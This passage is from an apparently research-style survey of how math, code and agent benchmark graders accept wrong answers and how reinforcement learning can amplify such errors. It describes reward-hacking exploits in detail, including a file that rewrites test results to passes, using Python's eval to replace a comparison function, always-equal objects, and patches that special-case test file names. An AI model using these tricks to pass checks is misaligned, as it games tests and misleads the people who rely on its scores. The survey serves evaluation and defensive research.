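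Python's `in` also ignores word boundaries. A reference of 12 matches 112 and 2012, "no" matches "know", and "refundable" matches "nonrefundable". Requiring whole words would fix these, but the usual regular-expression test counts a hyphen as a word boundary, so "refundable" would still match "non-refundable".

Short references are the easiest to match by accident. A string of 200 random digits has about an 86 percent chance of containing a given two-digit number and about an 18 percent chance of containing a given three-digit number. An agent that prints everything it has found will pass many tests with short references without identifying the correct number.

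Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist for benchmark developers that substring tests handle negation, resist systematic listing of possible answers, and use references too complex to guess. The first two are difficult to achieve with a substring test alone. Rejecting any output that contains "not" would reject a correct answer such as "The answer is Paris, not London", and detecting a list requires identifying what else in the output counts as an answer.

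### Printing the database in τ-bench

τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests for an airline or an online shop. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and can change records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and for some tasks it also checks whether the agent's replies contain required text.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that outputs all the data. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. They attribute a 40 percent overestimate to agents listing every possible answer, but most of it has another cause.

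Many τ-bench tasks are impossible on purpose. For instance, a customer may ask for a refund on a ticket that the rules don't allow the agent to refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and so passes if the task requires no text in the reply. This do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of airline tasks and 6.0 percent of retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o solved 35 percent of the airline tasks.

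| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Gain from printing | 2 points | 3.6 points |

Printing the database passes only those additional tasks whose required text is part of the data or is as short as "4". The weak substring test therefore accounts for 2 and 3.6 percentage points. The larger remainder comes from tasks that reward inaction, which repairing the substring test would not have fixed.

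Subtracting 40 points from a published τ-bench score would not correct it, because a capable agent may pass some of the same tasks properly, by checking the ticket and refusing the refund. The spamming agent's score is the most these flaws could have contributed.

Both trivial agents also look perfectly reliable. τ-bench reports how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at a task, which normally lowers the scores of agents whose behavior varies. Zhu and colleagues found that the score of an agent that always prints the same data did not depend on the number of attempts, because the agent gets the same result every time.

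### WebArena's string tests

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map service. Zhu and colleagues estimate that its grading overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. If those percentages are of all tasks, they amount to about 11 to 42 tasks.

One cause is a substring test that ignores everything in a reply except the matching text, so an agent can pass by copying out a page's contents. Another is the language model that judges some answers. It accepted empty replies when the correct response was that the task could not be done. It also marked a wrong travel time as correct. A user asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. Zhu and colleagues don't separate the two causes,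 so the share due to substring tests is unknown.

H Company, which develops agents that operate computers, replaced both kinds of string test in WebArena with a majority vote of five judgments by the language model GPT-4.1. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 176 tasks had required a reply to include certain text and 45 had required an exact match. The change could lower scores on the 176 tasks, where replies with irrelevant or contradictory text no longer pass automatically, and raise them on the 45, where harmless differences in wording no longer cause a failure.

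The size of either effect is unknown. The company's agent scored 67.4 percent without task corrections and 69.6 percent after the team also corrected 71 tasks, but the language model judged the answers in both cases, so the difference measures only the corrections. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of language model evaluation at 5 to 10 percent, which is at least as large as the overestimate Zhu and colleagues found. The travel-time example shows how such a replacement can go wrong, since a search for "63" would have rejected the agent's reply.

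### Lists scored only by their correct items

Some questions have several correct answers, and a grader may give credit for each one that the model finds. The usual measure is recall, the share of reference items that appear in the answer. If $R$ is the set of reference items and $A$ the set of submitted ones, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Extra items in an answer don't affect its recall. If a question's solutions are 2 and 3, the answer "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" has a recall of 1, the same as "2, 3".

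With one reference item, recall is 1 if the model's list contains it and 0 otherwise, which is the any-match rule. The average gain from hedging is the same for longer references, because a model that lists $k$ of $n$ equally likely items at random finds on average a fraction $k/n$ of the reference items.

Code graders contain the same weakness when they check only that the expected values are present:

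```python
all(p in primes_below(20) for p in [2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19])
```

A function that returns every integer from 0 to 19 passes this test. Comparing the two collections as sets would catch the extra numbers, provided that order and repetition don't matter.

When partial credit is useful, a grader can combine recall with precision, which for a list is the share of submitted items that are correct. FlexRAG calculates both from the words in an answer and takes their harmonic mean, F1. For the reference "Paris", the answer "London Paris Rome" has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

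F1 reduces the reward for hedging but does not remove it. With one reference item, a list of $k$ answers that includes it has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$. If all $n$ candidates are equally likely, the expected score is

$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{k+1}=\frac{2k}{n(k+1)}.$$

If exactly one of $n$ equally likely candidates is correct, a model's expected F1 score is $1/n$ for a single answer, $4/(3n)$ for two, and close to $2/n$ for a long list. The model can therefore almost double its expected score by listing many candidates. When the probabilities differ, adding a second answer raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely as the first. Scoring by precision alone removes this incentive, but it gives full marks to a model that lists only one of ten correct items. Requiring an exact match with the whole set avoids both problems but gives no partial credit.

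*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose F1 reward stayed at 0.50 during training while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Longer lists of answers are one possible explanation, but an answer can also share words with the reference in other ways. Whatever the cause, the case shows that F1 can miss a decline in fully correct answers.

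### How much extraction changes a score

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, which compares graders on outputs from Qwen3 models, provides the clearest measurements. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models had learned to box their answers and often left that line out. Adding a search for boxed answers therefore raised scores by 59.6 percentage points on MATH-500 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

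On the 2024 AIME, the same change raised the smaller model's score from 5.00 to 73.33 percent. Switching to Math-Verify then added only 2.5 points, because AIME answers are all integers and rarely need symbolic matching.

How answers are extracted can also determine whether training appears to help. The comparison included both models after 100 training steps with CRISP, which teaches a model to reason more briefly. CRISP also made their answers plainer, and more of them appeared only on the requested line.

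| Grader | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55 | 84.97 | 35.05 | 84.17 |
| Same, with boxes as fallback | 78.15 | 85.70 | 71.73 | 84.55 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | 94.53 | 91.00 |

The smaller model's score rose by 66 points under the first grader but fell by more than 3 points under Math-Verify on the same outputs. Part of that loss comes from extraction, because Math-Verify's default patterns for unboxed answers recognize numbers and arithmetic but miss words, letters and many expressions. For example, if a trained model wrote "Answer: north" without a box, Math-Verify marked it wrong.

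To fix this, the post adds a second pass that takes the text from the "Answer:" line, puts it in a box and runs Math-Verify again. An output passes if either attempt succeeds. The second pass accepted another 129 of the 4,000 outputs from the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 219 from the larger one, or 3.2 and 5.5 percentage points. Before training, it added at most 0.73 points. With only this change to extraction, the smaller model scores less than a point worse after training, and the larger one scores at least 1.2 points better instead of worse.

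The double pass is also an any-match rule. An output with 12 in a box and 6 on the "Answer:" line passes whether the reference is 12 or 6. Since many of the trained models' outputs had no box, most of the newly accepted answers may well be correct, but the post doesn't report how many outputs gave two different values. Using the second pass only when the output has no box would still recover the unboxed answers it was added for, without giving outputs with conflicting answers a second chance to match.

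Verma gives a case in which permissive extraction made a model look worse. The evaluation stopped each output after 512 tokens. The model's reasoning used up that limit before it reached the boxed answer, so the grader fell back on the last number, which was an intermediate result. After Verma repaired the evaluation, the trained model scored 90.5 percent and the original 89.5 percent on 200 questions, a difference of two answers. The repair also raised the token limit and turned off the model's long reasoning, so the effect of the fallback alone is unknown. The case still shows why a high extraction rate is a poor sign of quality, since the last-number rule found an answer in almost every output, including those that had been cut off before giving one.

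### Requiring one answer in one place

Verma recommends asking for a boxed answer and failing any output that doesn't contain exactly one box. The published extractor returns nothing for such outputs, or if the only box is empty or has no closing brace. A model then can't get credit for a number left over from its reasoning, and a truncated output counts as a missing answer.

Such a grader can be criticized for testing formatting. Hugging Face's old leaderboard required models to write "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct". Some models followed the example solutions' mathematics but not their wording, and failed. Hugging Face considered this a flaw because the benchmark was meant to measure mathematical ability. When it changed the grader, a few models' scores on some algebra problems rose by nearly 90 points. Similarly, in the Qwen3 comparison, a grader that required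 the "Answer:" line gave 18.55 percent to a model that had solved most of the problems.

These cases are a reason not to require an answer format that a model was not trained to use, but they don't support accepting several different answers. Qwen3 regained most of its lost points when the grader looked for a box after failing to find an "Answer:" line, and the grader still graded only one answer. A benchmark for many models can check for several formats in a fixed order.

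Failing every output with more than one box is stricter than necessary, because a model may box the same value in its reasoning and again at the end, or write 1/2 in one box and 0.5 in another. The grader can first compare the extracted answers with each other and fail the output only if they differ in value. For a hedge inside a single box, such as `\boxed{12 or 6}`, the grader must compare the entire contents with the reference answer, because a substring test would pass it.

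Real corrections are harder to judge. If a model boxes 1, notices a mistake and boxes 2, its final answer is clear, so failing it when 2 is right is a false rejection. Taking the last box accepts the correction and still removes the gain from hedging, since only one answer counts. But it also passes the committee version of the club example, in which the model never chose an answer. Taking the last box is enough if the grader only needs to prevent models from gaining by listing several answers. If the user needs the model to commit to one answer, for example before issuing a refund, rejecting responses with conflicting answers is worth some extra false rejections.

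A model can learn the required format during training. Verma suggests stating it in the prompt and, if necessary, first fine-tuning the model on a few hundred worked solutions. PyTorch's parser instead gives a small reward for the format. By default, a wrong answer inside valid tags earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1.0. But if every response in a group is wrong and only one has the tags, GRPO gives that response the same advantage as if it had earned the full reward, because it scales rewards by their spread within the group. Once the model uses the tags every time, the bonus no longer distinguishes the responses. Verma's alternative rewards format only when the answer is also correct. This avoids rewarding wrong answers but doesn't help a model that hasn't yet produced a correct one in the right place.

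Benchmark graders could avoid much of the dispute about formatting by reporting missing, conflicting and wrong answers separately. The fallback to boxes found correct answers in 59.6 percent of the smaller Qwen3 model's outputs on MATH-500, so at least that many had no usable "Answer:" line. If a count of missing answers had been published next to the score of 18.55 percent, readers would have suspected the extraction rule straight away.

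## How common false acceptance is in math and code graders

Published false acceptance rates range from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

### Three measures

One measure of false acceptance is the share of graders that accept at least one wrong output, however unlikely a model is to produce it. Whether a grader has such a flaw doesn't depend on the model being graded, although researchers may miss flaws if they don't search thoroughly.

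The false acceptance rate depends on the model as well, because a flaw counts only when an output happens to trigger it.

Researchers also report the share of tasks an adversary can pass without solving them. That share depends on the adversary's skill and what it can see. Every success proves that a grader has a flaw, but some flaws, like the GAIA scorer's collisions, help only an adversary that already nearly has the answer.

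Measured rates of false acceptance vary widely on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which has a hand-written grader for each task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, removed one block of changes at a time from each correct patch. In 36 of 106 tasks (34 percent), the grader gave full marks to at least one of the incomplete patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write incorrect patches that would pass, and it succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8 percent). Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9 percent) were wrong.

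The 0.9 percent is one minus the precision, not the false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many wrong patches the graders rejected.

### Math graders on ordinary model outputs

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that each grader accepted, on four sets of math problems and one set of general science questions.

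| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| verl (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every cell. The average recall of 86 percent mentioned earlier matches that of the verl grader, the weakest of the three. The other two average 92 and 93 percent recall on mathematics.

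A false acceptance rate can be estimated from these results, because Huang and colleagues also ran a baseline that guessed at random on the answers Math-Verify had not passed. A random guesser's precision is roughly the share of correct answers in the pool, which was 18 percent for Skywork-OR1. For every 1,000 correct answers in that dataset, Math-Verify passed 877 and rejected 123. If those 123 were 18 percent of all rejections, it also rejected about 560 wrong answers. Its precision of 0.988 means that it passed about 11 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is then

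$$\frac{11}{11+560}\approx 1.9\%.$$

The same calculation gives rates between 0.5 and 1.3 percent for the other three math datasets. These estimates are rough because the guessing baseline is noisy and because GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, disagreed with human annotators on a few percent of answers, more than the rate being estimated. It is safe to conclude that Math-Verify passed very few of this model's wrong answers, but not that one dataset has twice the rate of another.

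### Rewrites with a known verdict

Xin's audit rewrites reference answers instead of using labels. It began with 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from existing math datasets, and Xin wrote the other 2,000 in forms that those datasets rarely contain, such as sets and intervals. A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite.

Some rewrites preserve the meaning, such as adding a final period or changing `\frac{1}{2}` to `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which only affects the size of the printed fraction. Others, such as adding 1 to an integer, make the answer wrong. Rewrites that add a box or a unit have no single correct verdict, because another program might reasonably handle boxes and units. Xin counted each grader's errors only on the forms that grader is meant to handle.

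Four graders returned 307,420 verdicts. On rewrites with the same meaning, they performed as follows:

| Grader | Inputs | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact, numeric, then symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

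The grader with three comparisons accepted every equivalent answer it finished checking. It crashed or timed out on the other 12.7 percent, so it needs a better parser rather than a looser comparison. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed with each other on 49.9 percent of the same pairs.

The range from 53.8 to 95.2 percent is evidence that configuration matters, but it doesn't predict how many correct answers a model would lose. Changes to whitespace and punctuation make up half the inputs in the two middle rows and 68 percent in the last. A model that never ends its answer with a period would avoid the most common of these failures. The inputs also differ between rows because each grader is meant to handle different forms.

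A high acceptance rate for equivalent answers also doesn't show that a grader rejects wrong ones, because a grader that passed everything would score 100 percent in this table. The published false acceptance results cover only the off-by-one answers described earlier.

### Rare errors and exact holes

Both sets of results make sense if the set of accepted answers is small but fixed. With a reference of 12,000 and a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the grader accepts only two wrong integers, 11,999 and 12,001. A model that uses the wrong formula or drops a factor of two will usually produce neither.

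The grader accepts an off-by-one answer when the reference is at least 10,000. If 2 percent of a model's wrong answers are off by one, and 16 percent of those have a reference that large, this flaw makes the grader accept 0.32 percent of all wrong answers. Xin measured a rate of 16 percent for the same flaw because every answer in that test was off by one.

A low average false acceptance rate can hide an error that occurs every time its condition is met. A grader that wrongly accepted 12,001 because of such an error will accept it again if someone resubmits it, whereas a grader that made mistakes at random would probably reject it the second time.

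A model can exploit some holes without knowing the correct answer. NVIDIA's grader accepts "0" when the reference is an equation ending in "= 0", so a model only needs to recognize the type of question. Such holes can be easy to exploit deliberately even if they rarely affect ordinary outputs.

### Planted errors in code and agent tasks

Researchers have also tested the task-specific graders of code and agent benchmarks by damaging correct solutions, as Du and colleagues did with GPU kernels.

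Zhang and colleagues audited 82 graders from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with one grading program per task. A language model read about 43,000 lines of code and reported 723 suspected flaws. A second model tried to refute each report, and any doubt was enough to discard it. Of the 158 remaining findings, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Another 19 were missing checks, 14 were crashes or undefined behavior, and 5 were inconsistencies.

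These are counts of findings, and one grader can have several. The team tested 70 findings by writing solutions based on them and running those solutions. The tests confirmed 36 findings and refuted 2. One solution failed to run, and 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's setup. The confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 graders, or 33 percent. Including findings that nobody tested raises the number to 62, or 76 percent. Since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests supported the finding, the true share could well be above a third.

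Zhang and colleagues don't divide the 91 lenient findings by cause, but most of their examples involve missing checks. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to an unknown customer. Another searches the source code of a statistics script for five text patterns. A single line that never runs can contain all five, so the grader passes a solution that uses random numbers in place of survival times. A third example, a grader for gene analysis, is closer to the comparison errors in earlier sections. Like recall, it gives credit for correct genes but doesn't penalize wrong ones.

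The same team damaged correct solutions on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has research tasks. They cut the reference script short or altered an output file, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1. On Terminal-Bench, the official graders accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions. The team reviewed the cases by hand and concluded that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. Sometimes the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. If all 89 rejections were right, the graders accepted 10 of 99 wrong solutions, or about 10 percent. Without the review, the rate would have appeared to be 33 percent. The corresponding figure for Terminal-Bench-Science, after review, is 5 of 105, or just under 5 percent.

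Errors in comparison logic are easier to isolate when the output is numerical. Rajan altered the reference outputs of 40 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks in 780 ways, including scaling them, adding noise and inserting NaN values. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted outputs outside their stated precision, including a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. The fifth accepted NaN in place of the optimal locations, because it checked only each table's number of rows and minimum value. At least four of these five graders, or roughly a tenth of the sample, had a tolerance that was too loose.

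A language model judge can also misapply the tolerance it is given. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, uses one model to judge all 500 tasks, with a stated tolerance of 5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues changed numbers by 6 percent, the judge still passed the answer on 40 tasks, and when they changed them by 4 percent, it rejected the answer on 100.

Agents can also do the requested work but make extra changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct runs on two benchmarks where agents operate everyday apps and business software. The graders passed 9 of the 261 runs with missing or altered work, and in all 9 the default value happened to be right. Among runs with extra changes, AppWorld's graders passed 6 that sent a payment request twice or added a song to a queue twice. WorkArena's form grader, called once after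 submission, passed all 36 valid runs that filled in a field the task didn't mention.

The grader misses the duplicate payment because of a comparison error. It matches requests to expected amounts by recipient, so two requests to one person become a single entry. The WorkArena error instead occurs because a script on the page records changes to other fields, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases that record. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code and warns that the counts don't measure how common such errors are.

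Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged 28 defects while building and auditing a benchmark in which agents repair or rebuild software. Twenty-four rejected correct work and only 2 accepted wrong work, the reverse of the pattern in the 91 lenient and 29 strict findings. The way developers find defects may explain much of the difference. They investigate when a strong model fails a task, but a wrong solution that passes looks like a success. Liu and colleagues at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

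Their log also contains a false acceptance that no stricter equality check would have prevented. A grader for a fluid simulation read an error measure from the program's own report. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by using formulas from the task description and reporting an error of zero.

### What an adversary can pass

The highest figures come from deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark and write a program that scores well without solving anything. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its programs passed nearly every task in nine of them. The flaws that made this possible were mostly unrelated to how the graders compare answers:

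| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Agent shares the grader's environment, or can write the output it reads | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld |
| Grader runs text from the agent as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Answers within the agent's reach, and gaps in scoring logic | MLE-Bench |
| Answers within the agent's reach, and weak string matching | WebArena |

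A nine-line file was enough to pass SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software issues. The testing program loads the file automatically, and the file changes each test's recorded result to a pass, however strict the assertions are.

AgentBench's database grader passes some answers to Python's `eval`. BenchJack's program used this to replace the comparison function with one that always returns `True`, so every answer matched. The effect resembles that of an always-equal object, but the fix is to stop running the agent's text as code, because even a perfect comparison function could be replaced this way.

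Weak string matching contributed to the main flaw only in WebArena, which uses the substring tests described earlier. Many of its tasks accept a reply that lists the integers from 0 to 999 along with "yes" and "no". Wang and colleagues rate this class of flaw among the less severe because its effect depends on the task. In the total of 219, a flaw that affects one task counts the same as one that affects the whole benchmark.

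Adversaries can also succeed without exploiting weak isolation. Rajan considered only patches that change the program under test and measured how many tasks had tests that a wrong patch could pass. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. The model then proposed patches intended to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches and compared each one that passed with the correct patch, first by text and then by behavior on 6 to 12 inputs.

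| Attacker | Tasks passed with different behavior | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because two valid fixes may behave differently in cases the issue doesn't cover. Changing the attacker more than doubled the rate with the same graders, so the rate means little without knowing which attacker was used.

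The first version of Rajan's paper gave 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4, and Xin and Gupta and Joshi both cite a similar figure. Rajan lowered the Sonnet 4 figure to 22.4 percent after finding that 3 of the 14 supposedly vulnerable tasks had passed only with the correct fix. This mistake is easy to make because a model can produce the correct patch without seeing it. Sonnet 5.5 did so, apart from formatting, in 28 of 91 passing attempts.

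The exploits Rajan describes for these tasks rely on missing tests. One patch skips the fix only when two specific test functions call the code. Another applies the right settings only for the file names in the test. In both cases the comparison works correctly on every input it receives, and a test with a different caller or file name would expose the patch. Rajan does not give a breakdown by cause, so the share due to comparison errors is unknown, but it is probably small.

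Later benchmarks vary widely in how many of their tasks accept a wrong solution. Sonnet 5.5, given one attempt per task in each of two settings, found a passing wrong solution for 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing. It found one for only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science.

An agent with an hour per task passed none of the 61 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks it finished. Four of those tasks have graders that accept altered versions of correct outputs, so an adversary would have had to do most of the work of solving the task before it could exploit the loose tolerance.

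### Wrong solutions among those that pass

Attacks show which wrong answers a grader can accept, but not how often models submit such answers when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. Its developers had kept agents' attempts at a task only if the final patch passed the tests. Of 873 such patches that differed in text from the known fix, 169 (19.4 percent) behaved differently from that fix on an input the issue described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A model reviewing the evidence judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9 percent) wrong.

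A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 cases the first had flagged and flagged 32 others. The estimate is therefore 6.4 percent if both models must agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. No human labeled any of these cases. The same kind of check gave 5.4 percent for training data from R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent for a set from NVIDIA.

The described errors again come from missing tests. One patch contains an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Two of the nine wrong patches in NVIDIA's set passed because the tests covered only other work from the same update, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue at all.

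Math-Verify's precision implies that 0.1 to 1.2 percent of the answers it passed were wrong. The false acceptance rates for code training data are several times higher, as one would expect if a test suite checks a few inputs and a math grader checks the whole answer. This comparison is rough because the models, tasks and reviewers all differ.

Estimates for code also vary with the definition of a wrong solution. Rajan arrived at 0.9 percent for DeepSWE by counting a solution as wrong only if there was a difference in behavior on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agreed. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE runs by generating tests aimed at requirements a patch might violate. TestJack used different runs and a different rule for confirming errors. The gap is too wide to treat either figure as the benchmark's error rate without a closer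 look at the disputed cases.

### Graders written by language models

There is less evidence on model-written graders, and the results depend heavily on how much screening the graders go through. The best result comes from Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They removed one assumption from each of a set of theorems and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a Python grader for counterexamples to each resulting false statement.

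For instance, the sum of two even integers is even. If the second integer need not be even, the statement is false, and 2 and 3 are a counterexample. A grader would check that the first number is even and the sum is odd. It can accept any valid counterexample, so it needs no reference answer.

Zouak and colleagues had one author check 177 grader decisions on answers from trained models. Of 101 accepted answers, 99 were valid, and of 76 rejected answers, 74 were invalid. They report a false-accept rate of 2.0 percent, but that is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The graders accepted 2 of the 76 wrong answers in the sample, or 2.6 percent. With so few cases, the true value behind the 2.0 percent figure could plausibly be as high as 7 percent.

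The graders in this sample had also passed a demanding selection. Gemini produced graders for 12,376 statements, and the researchers kept 4,707. The audited answers came from a test set in which each grader had accepted a counterexample proposed by Gemini. About two thirds of the problems used for reinforcement learning had no such counterexample, and the audit did not sample them. The graders also run each answer with `eval`, so a model could conceivably submit an object that compares equal to everything, unless something else blocks it. The researchers found no sign that their models had exploited the graders.

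Unscreened graders for larger tasks are much worse, mainly because they reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write graders for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave it each task but no solution, and ran it in seven ordinary coding agents and in their own system, Veritas, which adds guidance on writing graders.

The ordinary agents' graders accepted the correct reference solution on only 30 to 42 percent of tasks, and Veritas's graders did so on 45 percent. The graders were better at rejecting wrong work. On 89 incomplete or corrupted solutions, the best ordinary agent's graders gave the right verdict 91 percent of the time, and Veritas's did so 89 percent of the time. Their false acceptance rates were at most 9 and 11 percent, because missing verdicts also counted as errors.

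Some of the lenient graders have weaknesses that are also found in graders written by humans. In a customer-service task, an agent had to record that it had verified a customer's identity. One model-written grader accepted the run if the conversation contained a word such as "verify" and the customer's date of birth or address, so it passed a run in which the agent had made no record. In a task to locate damage in a metal plate, another grader checked only that the program returned a point on the plate, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the center.

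Rajan found a similar bias toward strictness in tests that Sonnet 4 wrote to block known wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the correct patch. Typical causes were a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

Running each test on the correct patch removes tests that wrongly reject it, but leaves tests that are too lenient. Rajan was able to check, by running them, 42 tests that had passed this screen and that a language model had judged effective. Sixteen passed both the correct patch and the wrong patch they were meant to block. A low rate of wrongly rejected correct patches after this screen is therefore no evidence that the remaining tests catch wrong ones. A grader's author also needs to run the tests on a wrong solution.

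### Weaknesses without a count

None of these studies reports how many graders accept an always-equal object or how often models submit one. Rajan would count a patch that returned such an object as an ordinary exploit. None of Wang and colleagues' eight classes is specific to it, and Zhang and colleagues sort their findings by whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. The Python puzzle study comes closest to measuring this, but its totals also include tampering.

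A researcher could find the share of vulnerable graders fairly easily by replacing each tested function's return value with an object that compares as equal to anything and recording which test suites still pass. Measuring how often models exploit the flaw would require searching their submissions.

The studies here also give no separate rates for several weaknesses in math graders: the option that accepts answers 100 times too large, rules that delete units, and outputs that pass because one of two conflicting answers is right. Huang and colleagues' precision figures limit the combined effect such errors could have had on the outputs they tested. Those figures don't limit the effect of equality overrides, because the graders in that study compared written answers and never received an object from the model's code.

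## What reinforcement learning does with a comparison that passes wrong answers

A grader's error rate on a fixed set of outputs can change during reinforcement learning, because the model's outputs change in response to the grader's verdicts. A wrong answer that was rare at the start can become common if the grader passes it.

### From verdicts to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save computation. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share $m$ of the group passes, the advantage formula given earlier simplifies to

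$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 12,000 and a policy generates eight responses. Three are correct, one gives 12,001, and four are far off. The table compares an exact grader with one whose tolerance accepts 12,001.

| Response | Advantage, exact grader | Advantage, loose grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12,000 (three responses) | +1.29 | +1.00 |
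| 12,001 (one response) | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| Far off (four responses) | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The loose grader rewards 12,001 instead of penalizing it, and weakens the reward for the correct answers. GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the update reinforces both the number and the miscounting that led to it.

The loose grader has a different effect when the policy is nearly perfect. If seven responses are correct and one wrongly answers 12,001, the grader passes all eight, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. With an exact grader, the wrong response would have had an advantage of −2.65.

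### Random errors

The simplest theory treats a grader's errors as coin flips. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate, $b$ the false rejection rate, and $c$ equal 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]=a+(1-a-b)\,c.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $a$, but the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses is still multiplied by $J=1-a-b$. A grader that passes 86 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.66, so it keeps about two thirds of that difference. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the difference again but not its sign.

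Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived that accuracy rises when $J$ is above zero, falls when it is below zero, and has no tendency to do either at zero. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards, they saw the switch between rising and falling accuracy at zero. In their mathematical model, noise that leaves $J$ positive changes only how long training takes.

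Because real runs have limited time, noise can lower their final scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' runs at a $J$ of 0.3 ended with scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds that noise also lowers the final accuracy if training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the penalty keeps its full strength while the signal shrinks.

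All of this assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. But a comparison that passes 12,001 once will pass it every time, so the error does not average out over many attempts as random errors would.

The grader's false acceptance rate can also change as the policy learns. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer, and the only wrong outputs it accepts are those containing a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in 1 percent of wrong outputs, $J$ is 0.99. If the policy learns to write the phrase every time, every output passes and $J$ falls to zero. The initial $J$ doesn't reveal this weakness, because it doesn't record which wrong answers passed.

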